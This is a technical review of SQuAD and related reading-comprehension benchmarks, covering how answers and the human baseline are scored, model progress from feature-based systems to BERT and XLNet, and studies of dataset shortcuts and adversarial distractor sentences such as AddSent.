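The statistical model's score fell as divergence rose, while people's scores stayed about the same. Rajpurkar and colleagues suggested using the size of this fall to judge whether a model generalises in the right way. The measure doesn't cover general knowledge, so a model could pass this check and still fail on questions that need it.

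### Exact match and F1

Naver's copy of the scoring program, *Official evaluation script for v1.1 of the SQuAD dataset*, converts two answers to lower case and deletes punctuation, extra spaces and the words "a", "an" and "the" before comparing them. "The Denver Broncos" and "Denver Broncos" therefore count as the same answer.

Exact match gives 1 point if the result is identical to any of the accepted answers and 0 otherwise. F1, which parsing researchers calculate from matching brackets, is calculated here from shared words:

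F1 = 2 × shared words / (words in the system's answer + words in the accepted answer)

Suppose the accepted answer is "monsoon trough" and a system returns "movement of the monsoon trough". Without "the", the system's answer has four words. Exact match is 0. Two of the four words are in the accepted answer, so precision is 2/4. Both accepted words are in the system's answer, so recall is 2/2. F1 is 2 × 2 / (4 + 2), or 0.67.

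If a question has several accepted answers, the program calculates F1 against each and keeps the highest value. So if a second worker had highlighted "movement of the monsoon trough", the same response would earn full marks on both measures. The program then averages F1 over all questions.

Exact match is often too strict, but F1 can be too generous. If the accepted answer is "19 October 1512" and a system returns "19 October 1521", two of the three words match, so F1 is again 0.67. This wrong date gets the same score as the phrase about the trough, which is merely longer than necessary.

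### How the team measured human performance

Rajpurkar and colleagues calculated the human score from answers they had already collected. They scored the second worker's answer to each question against the other workers' answers, as if a system had returned it. On the test set, this gave 77.0% exact match and 86.8% F1.

These numbers measure how often one worker highlights the same words as another. On the 23% of questions where the second worker's answer matched no other worker's exactly, the average F1 was 43% ((86.8 − 77.0) / 23.0), so many of these answers must have partly overlapped with an accepted one. Rajpurkar and colleagues attribute most mismatches to non-essential phrases like "movement of the", though they give no count.

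The human score also depends on the kind of answer. On the development set, the second worker's F1 was 95.4% for people's names but 82.4% for verb phrases. Questions with longer answers may be harder to understand, but people are also more likely to disagree about where a longer answer begins and ends than about the boundaries of a name.

A system has more chances to match than the second worker does, because the scoring program compares a system's answer with all the workers' answers but compares the second worker's answer only with the other workers' answers. If only the second worker chose "movement of the monsoon trough", that worker gets 0 for exact match, while a system that returns the same words gets 1.

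Systems can also learn which phrasing most workers prefer. If each question's answer had two equally correct phrasings, and each worker independently chose the common one 80% of the time, the second of three workers would match at least one of the other two on 84% of questions. A system that always gave the common phrasing would match at least one of the three on 99.2%. The 15-point gap would not reflect a difference in reading ability, because every answer would be correct.

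Systems could learn SQuAD's style of answer from more than 87,000 training questions. The workers got no feedback on their answers, and at the recommended pace they had 24 seconds per question, for which they earned 6 cents. Members of Miller's team, who practised on this style of answer first, later scored 95.1% F1.

Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang accepted that scoring a single worker probably underestimates human accuracy. For SQuAD 2.0 they collected about five answers per question and used the most common one as the human answer. This reduces the effect of one worker's mistake or unusual choice of words.

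### Why the human score rose in version 1.1

The best-known human scores on SQuAD are the higher ones for version 1.1. In a blog post, *The Stanford Question Answering Dataset*, Rajpurkar (2017) reported human performance on the test set as 82.3% exact match and 91.2% F1. He described the same method, scoring one worker's answer against the rest, and did not explain the increase of 5.3 points in exact match and 4.4 in F1.

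A clean-up of the data is the most likely cause. Miller and colleagues repeated version 1.1's clean-up on their own data by making the spacing in answers consistent, filtering out malformed answers, and removing articles left with fewer than two questions per paragraph on average.

Deleting bad questions cannot explain much of the increase. Version 1.1 has 107,702 questions, only 83 fewer than the original paper reports, and still has 536 articles. Even if all 83 had been test questions on which the second worker scored 0, removing them would have raised exact match from 77.0% to only 77.7%.

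The original results also suggest that something was wrong with the second workers' answers in the test set. These answers had an exact match score of 80.3% on the development set and 77.0% on the test set, while the statistical model scored 40.0% and 40.4%. If the test questions were harder, the model's score should have dropped too. Faulty second answers would mainly lower the human score, because the model could still match another worker's answer.

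Blank answers may explain part of the change in the human score. If the original calculation counted each blank as wrong, and the clean-up replaced it with another worker's answer, the score would have risen. Blanks can't explain the whole change, because they would have to make up about 6.4% of the second answers to account for the change in exact match, but only 4.8% to account for the change in F1. A different choice of worker or a change to the scoring program could also have contributed.

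The human score rose by more than five points because of some combination of how the team prepared the answers and how it compared them, not because people had become better readers. That increase was far larger than the margin by which computers later beat the human score.

### The headlines of January 2018

In January 2018 Alibaba announced that its system had scored 82.44% exact match on SQuAD, against 82.304% for humans. Microsoft's system scored 82.650%. Fortune published Bloomberg's story on 15 January as *Computer AI Can Now Read Better Than You Do* (2018). Newsweek said in its headline that reading robots were putting "millions of jobs at risk". CNN wrote the next day that no machine had beaten humans on such a test before.

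The test set has 9,533 questions. Fortune wrote that Alibaba's system had answered more than 100,000, but that is the size of the whole dataset, most of which is for training. On the test set, Alibaba's lead was 13 questions and Microsoft's was 33. A score of about 82% on a test of this size has a 95% margin of error of about 0.8 percentage points, which is larger than either lead.

The record was also for exact match, which gives people no credit for an answer if they highlight a few extra words. Later that year, Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang still said that systems had passed humans only on this measure.

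*Are computers getting better than humans at reading?* (2018), by the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact, rejected the headlines' claim and gave an example of how the human score loses points. Asked for the home of the Scottish Parliament, one worker answered "Edinburgh" and two answered "Scottish Parliament building". The first worker understood the text, but "Edinburgh" shares no word with the other answer, so even its F1 score is 0.

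The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made a different objection. The Next Web quoted him as writing that SQuAD showed machines could highlight relevant passages, "not that they understand those passages." His objection is to the format, so it applies whatever the human score is. A system could beat well-trained people at highlighting and still be unable to explain why a character in a story did something.

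Yoav Goldberg, a language-processing researcher at Bar-Ilan University, told reporters that the designers had collected human answers to assess the quality of the dataset, "not the humans' abilities". That fairly describes what the human score can measure, but the designers had invited readers to treat it as a measure of human ability. Rajpurkar and colleagues called the score "human performance" in their abstract and used its lead over their model to argue that the dataset was a good challenge for research. The leaderboard listed the human score in the top row, above the systems.

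Full Fact also disputed CNN's claim of a first, since IBM's Watson had beaten two former champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Watson's opponents were named experts playing for a million-dollar prize. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) contrasts such matches with language benchmarks, whose designers often estimate the human baseline "naively or vaguely" and then treat it as a fixed level for systems to beat.

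Human scores from different datasets aren't interchangeable either. Miller and colleagues note that human F1 differs by 10 points between SQuAD 1.1 and NewsQA, a similar dataset of news articles. People's reading ability doesn't vary that much between datasets, so most of the difference must come from the questions, the texts and how each team collected its answers.

Sen and Saffari (2020), in *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?*, wrote that models had reached superhuman scores on datasets such as SQuAD but had yet to outperform humans at answering questions in general. The headlines had left out this distinction. The paper's conclusion was based on the models of 2020, but later models also need to be tested on other questions before their SQuAD scores can be taken as evidence of broader ability.

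### Scoring answers that a model writes itself

SQuAD's early systems picked the first and last words of an answer from the passage, but today's language models write their own answers, often in full sentences, and the original scoring rules handle these badly. If the question is what causes precipitation to fall, a model might write "Precipitation falls because of gravity." The accepted answer is "gravity", so exact match is 0 and F1 is 2 × 1 / (5 + 1), or 0.33. A correct explanation of 19 words that mentions gravity once gets an F1 of only 0.10, so F1 mostly rewards short answers when used this way.

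The simplest solution is to keep the old scoring rules and tell the model to reply with a short phrase from the passage. The score then also depends on how well the model follows that instruction, so a correct answer loses most of its marks if the model adds a polite sentence.

Researchers can instead award the point whenever the response contains an accepted answer. This works for the sentence about gravity, but it would also accept "It falls because of air pressure, not gravity." A model could also improve its score by listing several possible answers.

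For longer answers, researchers commonly have people mark the responses or use a second language model as a judge. The judge model receives the question, the accepted answer and the response, and marks the response as correct or incorrect. It can give credit for a correct answer that is worded differently from the accepted one, which word-overlap measures often miss. Judging by meaning also lets researchers include questions that SQuAD had to exclude, such as those about a character's motives.

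A model used to judge answers makes mistakes, and they may not affect all systems equally. Suppose two systems each answer 90% of the questions correctly, and the judge never accepts a wrong answer. If it rejects 3% of the first system's correct answers because of their wording, but only 1% of the second's, the scores are 87.3% and 89.1%, and the second system appears almost two points better. Researchers can look for this bias by having people mark a sample of each system's answers and comparing their marks with the judge's.

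If researchers change the scoring method, they also need to rescore the workers' answers with the new method before comparing a model with human performance. A judge that scores by meaning should accept both "monsoon trough" and "movement of the monsoon trough", so the workers who scored 82.3% on exact match would probably score higher.

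## How models raised their reading comprehension scores

When SQuAD came out in 2016, the best program scored 51% F1, and one that mainly counted shared words scored 20%. By 2019 the best score was 95%. Every system could train on the same 87,599 labelled questions, so the gains came from how systems used them and, increasingly, from unlabelled text.

### Counting shared words and weighing features

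Rajpurkar and colleagues tested two kinds of program when they released SQuAD. Both used a parser and considered only the phrases it found as possible answers. These phrases included just 77.3% of the correct answers, which limited how high either program could score.

The simpler program, a sliding window, counts the words and word pairs that the question shares with the sentence around each candidate. It keeps the candidates with the highest count and breaks ties with the word-matching method from MCTest. It scored 20% F1, compared with 4% for random guessing. Counting shared words can find the right sentence about precipitation, but it can't show that the cause is "gravity" rather than "atmospheric water vapor".

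The other program, logistic regression, scores each candidate by adding up learned weights, one for each feature the candidate has. For example, one feature is that the question contains "cause" and the word "under" is attached to the candidate. If candidates with this feature are often correct in the training questions, its weight rises. Rajpurkar and colleagues generated 180 million features, most of them word pairs like this one or paths through the dependency tree from a word shared with the question to the candidate. The program scored 51.0% F1.

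To find out which features mattered, the team removed one group at a time.

| Features removed | F1 on training questions | F1 on development questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.7% | 51.0% |
| Matching-word counts | 91.7% | 48.1% |
| Tree paths | 91.4% | 46.4% |
| Word pairs | 53.5% | 45.4% |
| Word pairs and tree paths | 33.9% | 35.8% |

Removing any one of the other six groups lowered the score by 1.3 points or less. Removing word pairs and tree paths together lowered it by 15 points, more than the sum of the drops from removing each alone, so each group partly makes up for the absence of the other.

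The word pairs also explain most of the gap between 91.7% on the training questions and 51.0% on new ones. Removing them lowered the training score by 38 points but the development score by less than six, so the program had memorised much of what it learned from them. The program treats every word as a separate item, so a weight for "cause" and "under" doesn't help with "reason" and "because of", and 88,000 questions can't contain every useful pair.

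### How an attention reader finds an answer

Neural readers reduce this problem by representing each word as a vector, which is a list of numbers. Words with similar uses have similar vectors, so what a network learns about "cause" partly carries over to "reason". Chen and colleagues built a reader of this kind for the CNN questions, where the answer is one of the coded names in the article. They started from GloVe vectors, which other researchers had computed from large amounts of unlabelled text.

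The reader first runs a recurrent network over the article in both directions. This gives each word *i* a vector *pᵢ* that also reflects the words around it. A second network turns the question into a single vector *q*. The reader then computes how well each word in the article matches the question, and converts the match scores into attention weights:

*sᵢ* = *q*ᵀ *W* *pᵢ*

*αᵢ* = exp(*sᵢ*) / Σⱼ exp(*sⱼ*)

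*W* is a matrix of weights that the network learns in training. The attention weights are all positive and add up to 1. If an article had only four words, with match scores of 3, 1, 0 and 0, their attention weights would be 0.81, 0.11, 0.04 and 0.04.

Finally, the reader mixes the word vectors in these proportions and compares the result with each name in the article:

*o* = Σᵢ *αᵢ* *pᵢ*

answer = the name *a* with the highest value of *wₐ*ᵀ *o*

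Here *wₐ* is a learned vector for the name *a*. The training data give the correct name for each question but don't mark the relevant sentence, so the network has to learn where to put its attention weights from the answers alone.

Chen and colleagues compared the reader with a classifier that used hand-designed features. The classifier scored 67.9% on the CNN test set and the reader 72.7%. On the 100 questions the team had sorted by hand, both systems answered all 13 exact matches correctly, but the reader got 39 of the 41 paraphrased questions right and the classifier 32. In one paraphrased question, somebody understands why a player won't take part in his tournament, while in the article he reports that the player called to say he wouldn't play. The difference of seven questions is small, but it appears on paraphrased questions, where one would expect word vectors to help.

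The matching formula made a difference too. Hermann and colleagues had built a reader with the same design but a more complicated formula for *sᵢ*, and it scored 63.0% on the same data. Chen and colleagues made three changes to that reader and thought only the new formula mattered.

### Choosing where an answer starts and ends

On SQuAD, a model also has to identify where the answer begins and ends. In *Machine Comprehension Using Match-LSTM and Answer Pointer*, Wang and Jiang (2016) tried two ways of doing this. Their network, Match-LSTM, goes through the passage word by word, computing attention weights over the words of the question at each step. One version then picks the answer's words one at a time until it predicts a stop. The other picks only the first and last words and returns the text from one to the other.

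Match-LSTM did better when it predicted only where the answer started and ended, with a development F1 of 71.2% compared with 68.2%. Rajpurkar and colleagues give its first test score as 70.3%. Wang and Jiang later reported 73.7% for a single network and 77.0% for five copies combined. The single network had 1.4 million weights and needed no parser, so it could return any span of the passage.

Some of the improvement came from fitting the model to the benchmark. Wang and Jiang gained 1.5 points by ruling out candidate answers longer than 15 words, which helped because most SQuAD answers are short. F1 still fell to about 55% on answers of more than nine words, and "why" questions were the hardest.

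Seo, Kembhavi and colleagues (2016) introduced BiDAF in *Bi-Directional Attention Flow for Machine Comprehension*. The model compares every word of the passage with every word of the question. It uses these similarities in two directions, to find which question words matter for each passage word and which passage words matter most for the question. Chen's reader blends the whole article into one vector, but BiDAF keeps a separate vector for each passage word and attaches the results from both directions to it.

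BiDAF uses these vectors to compute the probability that the answer starts at each word and the probability that it ends there. It returns the span whose start and end probabilities have the highest product. Suppose the start probability is 0.6 for "monsoon" and 0.3 for "movement", and the end probability is 0.9 for "trough". Then "monsoon trough" scores 0.54 and "movement of the monsoon trough" scores 0.27.

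BiDAF scored 77.3% F1 on the test set, and 81.1% with twelve copies combined. When Seo and colleagues gave every passage word the same average of the question words, instead of an average weighted by relevance to that passage word, F1 on the development set fell from 77.3% to 67.7%.

BiDAF's first recurrent layer, trained only on SQuAD's labelled questions, learned to associate "when" with dates. In the GloVe vectors, the passage words closest to "when" include "after", "he" and "but". After the recurrent layer, they include 1945, 1991 and 1971. The GloVe vectors, which were trained on unlabelled text, also helped. Without them, BiDAF had only the spelling of each word to work with, and its F1 fell to 66.8%.

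Seo and colleagues sorted 50 of BiDAF's exact-match errors by hand. In half of them, the system had found the right place but got the answer's boundaries wrong, giving "1 to 7" instead of "articles 1 to 7". Another 28% involved grammar or ambiguity. For example, one passage mentions a piece of paper on which Luther had written his last statement. When asked what people later discovered "written by Luther", BiDAF answered "A piece of paper" instead of "his last statement". Only one error was on a question that required combining several sentences.

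### Pretraining the whole network

GloVe gives each word one fixed vector, so a network still has to learn from labelled questions how words combine. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) instead pretrained an entire network, BERT, on unlabelled text. BERT is a transformer, a network in which each layer uses attention to update each word's vector based on all the other words.

BERT was pretrained on 3.3 billion words from books and the English Wikipedia, which is also the source of SQuAD's passages. A program hid 15% of the words at random, and the network learned to predict them from the words on both sides, a cloze test like the CNN questions. The network also learned to tell whether one piece of text had followed another in the original document.

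To fine-tune BERT for SQuAD, Devlin and colleagues fed it the question and the passage as one sequence. They added only two new vectors, *S* for the start of the answer and *E* for the end. If *Tᵢ* is BERT's final vector for word *i*, then

probability that the answer starts at *i* = exp(*S* · *Tᵢ*) / Σⱼ exp(*S* · *Tⱼ*)

and *E* gives the end in the same way. In the large version of BERT, the two vectors add 2,048 weights to 340 million existing ones. Fine-tuning adjusts all of them, but it took only about 30 minutes on one of Google's specialised processors.

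On the SQuAD 1.1 test set, a single BERT model scored 91.8% F1 and an ensemble of seven scored 93.2%, both above the human baseline of 91.2%. The models were also trained on TriviaQA, which added at most 0.4 points. An ensemble called nlnet had already passed the baseline with 91.7%, but it had no up-to-date public description, so it is unclear how much its score depended on unlabelled text.

Using the context on both sides of a word helped a lot. A smaller BERT scored 87.9% F1 on the development set with both sides, but 77.8% when Devlin and colleagues limited it to the words on the left. Adding a two-way recurrent layer to the left-only model during fine-tuning recovered about seven of the ten lost points.

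*XLNet* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2019) changed the pretraining task. If pretraining hides both words of "New York" in "New York is a city", BERT predicts each word without using the other. XLNet predicts hidden words one after another in a random order, so it can use "New" to predict "York". Trained on the same text with nearly the same settings, XLNet scored 94.0% on the development set, compared with 92.8% for the best of three BERT variants. Trained on more than eight times as much text, XLNet scored 95.1%.

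But much of the progress after BERT came from better training and more text, not a new kind of model. *RoBERTa* (Liu, Ott and colleagues, 2019) kept BERT's design and trained it for longer, on up to 160 gigabytes of text instead of 16. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, this raised development F1 from 90.9% to 94.6%, and XLNet's changes added about half a point more, for a score of 95.1%.

The table gives test scores for single systems. The first two are for version 1.0 of SQuAD and the rest for version 1.1.

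| System | What was new | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sliding window | Counts words shared with the question | 20.0% |
| Logistic regression | Weighs word pairs and sentence structure | 51.0% |
| Match-LSTM | Matches words by learned vectors and picks two ends | 73.7% |
| BiDAF | Compares every passage word with every question word | 77.3% |
| BERT | Pretrains the whole network on unlabelled text | 91.8% |
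| XLNet | Changes the pretraining task and adds much more text | 95.1% |

### How many labelled questions a pretrained model needs

Yogatama, de Masson d'Autume and colleagues (2019), in *Learning and Evaluating General Linguistic Intelligence*, trained a network with BERT's architecture on SQuAD without any pretraining. Its F1 was only 14.9%, lower than the sliding window's, while the pretrained version reached 86.5%. SQuAD's 88,000 training questions were enough for some models to learn from, since BiDAF scored 77.3% with them. BiDAF's designers had built in the comparison between question and passage, which a transformer has to learn.

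The design of the network still matters after pretraining. *TRANS-BLSTM* (2020) reports that swapping BERT's transformer for a recurrent network with the same number of layers lowered F1 from 90.1% to 83.4%.

Pretrained models still needed many labelled examples at first. Yogatama and colleagues found that BERT needed about 40,000 SQuAD questions to come close to its best score. Labels from other datasets could replace some of these. After training on several other labelled tasks, including TriviaQA, BERT scored 62.9% before training on any SQuAD questions. Training on all of SQuAD then raised its score to 87.1%, only slightly above the 86.5% it reached without the extra tasks, so the other labels helped mainly early in SQuAD training.

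In *Few-Shot Question Answering by Pretraining Span Selection*, Ram, Kirstain and colleagues (2021) got much higher scores with few labels by making the pretraining task resemble SQuAD. Their program finds words and phrases that occur more than once in a passage and hides all but one occurrence. If "Roosevelt" appears three times, the program hides two of them, and the model has to point to the third. During fine-tuning, a real question replaces the hidden name. They called the model Splinter and compared it with standard pretrained models of similar size.

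| Labelled SQuAD questions | Best standard model, F1 | Splinter, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18.2% | 54.6% |
| 128 | about 56% | 72.7% |
| 1,024 | 77.8% | 82.8% |

With 128 labelled questions, Splinter scored within about a point of Match-LSTM, which had used 87,599. Splinter also scored 17 points higher than the best standard model trained on 128 questions. Both models used the same code and pretraining text, so the gap must come from Splinter's new pretraining task and the answer layer that goes with it. RoBERTa scored only about 40% with 128 questions, even though it had trained on far more text.

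*When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?* (2020) suggests that, on many tasks, pretraining on large amounts of text also makes the information in a model's vectors easier for a small classifier to use.

GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights that OpenAI introduced in 2020, did without fine-tuning altogether. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), researchers placed a few solved examples before each new question and left the model's weights unchanged. The results varied widely between datasets:

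- On CoQA, which has questions in the form of a conversation, GPT-3 scored 85 F1, within three points of people.
- On SQuAD 2.0 it scored 69.8 F1, almost ten points more than without examples. This slightly exceeded the best fine-tuned system in the 2018 paper that introduced the dataset.
- On DROP, where many questions require counting or arithmetic, it beat that dataset's original fine-tuned BERT baseline but remained well below people.
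- On RACE, the Chinese school exams, it was 45% behind the best system.

Fine-tuned BERT, a far smaller model, had scored 83.1 F1 on SQuAD 2.0, so a large labelled training set was still a considerable advantage in 2020.

These results suggest that the role of the labelled dataset changed around 2018. Before then, networks learned to relate a question to a passage mostly from SQuAD's training questions. Afterwards, they learned this mostly from unlabelled text, and training on the labelled questions mainly adapted them to the task, for example to how long an answer should be. The test questions therefore increasingly measured abilities that models had acquired from unlabelled text. Yogatama and colleagues also found that models fine-tuned on one question set did poorly on others, so part of what they learned from the labels was specific to that set.

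### Choosing pretraining methods by test score

Even if models learned mostly from unlabelled text, labelled datasets could still have driven progress by helping researchers decide which pretraining methods to keep. For example, three teams used reading questions to test BERT's second pretraining task, which was to predict whether one piece of text follows another.

| Team and test | With the task | Without it |
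|---|---|---|
| Devlin and colleagues, SQuAD 1.1 | 88.5% | 87.9% |
| Liu and colleagues, SQuAD 1.1 | 90.4% | 90.6% |
| Liu and colleagues, RACE | 64.2% | 65.6% |
| Yang and colleagues, SQuAD 2.0 | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| Yang and colleagues, RACE | 66.8% | 66.7% |

Devlin and colleagues kept the next-sentence prediction task, partly because removing it lowered the score more on another test, while the other two teams dropped it. Liu and colleagues suspected that Devlin's comparison had removed the task but still fed the network text in pairs of segments, a format designed for it. The shared tests let later teams check BERT's design and reverse one of its choices within a year.

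Researchers could have made some of these choices without labelled data, by measuring how well a model predicts hidden words in new text. Devlin and colleagues compared six sizes of BERT, and the sizes that predicted hidden words better also scored higher on a labelled test of whether one sentence follows logically from another. So researchers could have chosen the largest model from word prediction alone. But they needed questions with known answers to find out whether better word prediction improves reading comprehension, and whether BERT's second training task was worth keeping, since that task doesn't involve predicting hidden words.

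Liu and colleagues didn't necessarily need SQuAD to show that RoBERTa's longer training and extra text helped. They also used RACE and tests of other language skills, and scores rose on all of them. A gain that large would probably have shown up on any reasonable reading test. The choice of test matters more for differences of a point or less, like most of those in the table, because these could depend on the habits of one dataset's question writers.

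Choosing methods by test score also favours those that suit the test's format. Ram and colleagues designed Splinter for answers that appear word for word in the passage, and tested it only on datasets with such answers. Its score of 72.7% with 128 questions is therefore weak evidence about how few labels a model needs when it has to work out an answer that the passage doesn't state.

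## Testing for shortcuts by removing or altering the text

A model can answer a reading question correctly without understanding the text by using a shortcut, a pattern in the data that leads to the right answer. From 2017 on, researchers looked for shortcuts by changing the tests. They hid the passage or the question, added misleading sentences, asked questions that the passage doesn't answer, and made small edits that change the right answer. On one altered version of SQuAD, the average score of sixteen models fell by half.

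### Hiding the question or the passage

If a question requires reading, a model that gets only the question, or only the passage, should do little better than guess. In a partial-input test, researchers hide one part of every training and test example, train a model from scratch on the rest, and score it. They retrain because a model trained on complete examples might fail on incomplete ones simply due to their unfamiliar format, which would conceal any shortcut.

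Kaushik and Lipton ran such tests on five datasets in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?* (2018). They left the models unchanged and replaced either the question or the passage with useless text. For the passage-only test, they gave each passage a random question but kept the original answer. For the question-only test, they replaced the passage with random words. If the answer had to come from the passage, they scattered the possible answers among those words.

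One of the datasets was bAbI, a set of 20 small tasks meant to show researchers what their systems get wrong. A program writes the stories and questions from templates, using only about 150 different words. Models given only the passage, without the question, reached 50% or more on 14 of the 20 tasks. On task 20 they scored 100%, the same as the full model. On task 18, a model given only the question scored 91%, compared with 93% for the full model.

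The results for the other datasets varied widely. The SQuAD figures are F1 and the rest are accuracy.

| Dataset | Full input | Question only | Passage only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children's Book Test, names | 74.9% | 50.6% | 40.8% |
| Children's Book Test, common nouns | 70.7% | 54.0% | 36.7% |
| Children's Book Test, verbs | 52.5% | 55.7% | 36.0% |
| Children's Book Test, prepositions | 55.2% | 56.9% | 30.1% |
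| CNN | 77.8% | 25.6% | 38.3% |
| Who-did-What | 67.0% | 41.8% | 52.2% |
| SQuAD | 79.1% | 4.0% | 14.8% |

On the verbs and prepositions of the Children's Book Test, the question-only model beat the full one. This fits Hill and colleagues' finding that people don't need the wider story to fill in these words. Kaushik and Lipton also found that one network did as well on names with only the last sentence of the story (22.8%) as with all 20 sentences (22.6%). This is weak evidence about the test, because a better model scored 74.9% on the same kind of question, so the weaker network may have been bad at using long stories.

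Who-did-What removes a person's name from the first sentence of a news article and supplies another article about the same events. Unlike the CNN questions, it leaves the other names in place. Kaushik and Lipton suspect that models memorised facts about particular people. If they did, that would support Hermann and colleagues' decision to replace names with codes.

Scores dropped by far the most on SQuAD, which Kaushik and Lipton called unusually carefully designed. Part of the drop comes from the answer format, because a question-only model had to pick out a phrase among random words and could at best look for the right type of answer, such as a date for a "when" question. But the passage-only score of 14.8% shows that a model can't easily predict what a question writer will ask about.

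Kaushik and Lipton recommended that researchers report partial-input scores with every new dataset and every new model. They worried that researchers had little reason to comply, because conferences may be more likely to accept papers that leave out unflattering results.

### Give-away words in inference data

Researchers found the same problem in natural language inference, a task closely related to reading comprehension. A system receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), contradicts it (contradiction), or does neither (neutral). To build SNLI, a large dataset for this task, its designers showed crowdworkers a photo caption as the premise and asked them to write one hypothesis of each kind.

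One caption describes a woman selling bamboo sticks to two men on a loading dock. A worker wrote an entailed sentence that mentions "at least three people", a neutral one in which the woman is helping to provide for her family, and a contradiction in which she is not taking money. Many workers used the same tricks, making the caption vaguer for entailment, adding a purpose for neutral, and putting in a negation for contradiction.

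In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. It labelled 67% of SNLI's test items correctly, compared with 34% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI, a similar dataset with more varied text, it scored about 53%, compared with 35% for the most common label.

To find the give-away words, Gururangan and colleagues calculated how much more often each word occurs with a label than it would by chance:

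PMI(word, label) = log [ *p*(word, label) / (*p*(word) × *p*(label)) ]

If a third of all hypotheses are contradictions, but 80% of those containing a certain word are, the ratio is 2.4 and the word's score is the natural logarithm of that, 0.88. A word unrelated to the label scores 0. The words most typical of contradictions in SNLI included "nobody", "sleeping" and "cat". Sleeping contradicts almost any activity, and "cat" is an easy way to contradict a caption about a dog. Some of these habits may have come from the instructions, whose example of an entailed sentence included "animals" and "outdoors", which both became signs of entailment.

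Gururangan and colleagues then divided the items into "easy" ones, which their classifier got right, and "hard" ones, which it got wrong. The best of three full models scored 93.4% on SNLI's easy items and 72.7% on the hard ones. They concluded that such models rely heavily on the give-away words. But these words tend to point to the wrong label in the hard items, and 72.7% is still far above chance, so the model must have used the premise as well.

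*Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) points out that a high score on a partial-input test proves that a cue exists, but doesn't prove that models given the full input depend on it. Researchers can test for dependence by changing the premise so that the right label changes, then checking whether the model's answer changes too. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) credits Srikanth and Rudinger with proposing counterfactual tests for this purpose.

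Deleting the easy items can create new shortcuts. If designers remove every contradiction that contains "no", the remaining hypotheses with that word are all neutral or entailed, so "no" becomes a cue for those labels. Gururangan and colleagues suggested balancing such words across the labels instead.

### Two-paragraph questions that need only one

HotpotQA, a 2018 dataset, was an attempt to make questions harder by requiring facts from two Wikipedia paragraphs. In the standard version, a system receives those two paragraphs and eight irrelevant ones on similar subjects. One question asks for the former name of the animal that a certain nature reserve in the Congo protects. A reader is meant to learn from one paragraph that the reserve protects bonobos, and from another that people used to call the bonobo the pygmy chimpanzee. But only one of the ten paragraphs describes an animal, so a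 reader can answer without reading about the reserve.

Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, built a version of BERT that could not combine paragraphs. It read each paragraph separately, proposed an answer, and estimated the probability that the paragraph contained no answer. It then returned the answer from the paragraph where that probability was lowest. It scored 67.1% F1, within three points of the best system on the leaderboard.

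People could do this too. On 200 questions that link two paragraphs through a shared person or thing, graduate students scored 87.4% F1 with all ten paragraphs and 82.1% when Min and colleagues withheld one of the two that were supposed to be necessary. The team then sorted 100 such questions by hand:

- 27 really required both paragraphs.
- 35 had irrelevant paragraphs that were too easy to rule out, as in the bonobo question.
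- 26 contained more information than a reader needs. For example, a question about the founder of Kaiser Ventures adds that he was the father of modern American shipbuilding, but the company had only one founder.
- 8 were simple questions with the whole answer in one place.
- 4 had wrong or ambiguous answers.

HotpotQA also has questions that compare two things, such as which of two writers was born first. The single-paragraph model scored close to chance on those that clearly require both paragraphs, so the dataset did test some of what its designers intended.

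### Why passing a partial-input test is weak evidence

A partial-input test can only find patterns in the part of the input the model receives. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, showed this with an artificial dataset. They added one code letter to each premise and another to each hypothesis, so that the two letters together revealed the label.

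| | B in the hypothesis | D in the hypothesis | F in the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A in the premise | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| C in the premise | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
| E in the premise | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Each letter occurs once with every label, so a single letter doesn't help predict the label. In a dataset of just these nine pairs, a model given only the premise or only the hypothesis can't beat chance, but a model given both can score 100% without understanding the text.

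Feng and colleagues found a milder version of this in SNLI. A BERT classifier scored 70.1% when given only the hypothesis. With the last noun of the premise added, it scored 74.6% and solved 15% of the items it had previously missed. One item pairs the noun "camera" with the hypothesis "The young boy is crying." People near cameras tend to smile in the training data, and the model correctly labelled the pair a contradiction, which no person would do from that text alone.

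SQuAD's low partial-input scores therefore rule out shortcuts that use only the question or only the passage, but a model could still use a shortcut that needs both, such as finding the sentence that shares the most words with the question and picking a phrase of the right type from it.

### Adding a misleading sentence

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, tested for this shortcut with a procedure called AddSent. It ends the paragraph with an added sentence that resembles the question but doesn't answer it. They illustrate the procedure with the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?"

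1. A program changes the question's meaning by replacing nouns and adjectives with their opposites, and names and numbers with similar ones. "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign".
2. It picks a fake answer of the same type as the real one from a fixed list, here "Central Park".
3. It turns the altered question and the fake answer into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
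4. Five crowdworkers each correct the grammar, and three others reject any version that is still ungrammatical or that contradicts the real answer.

AddSent tries every approved version of the added sentence on the model and keeps the one that produces the worst answer. When Jia and Liang ran it on 1,000 SQuAD questions with sixteen published models, average F1 fell from 75.4% to 36.4%. In the four models they examined more closely, the answer came from the added sentence in 96.6% of new errors.

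A simpler version, AddOneSent, adds one of the approved sentences at random, without querying the model. The sixteen models averaged about 47% on it. A more aggressive version, AddAny, adds ten words that needn't form a sentence. It starts with random common words and swaps them one at a time for whichever word most lowers the model's expected score. Four models averaged 6.7% on this version.

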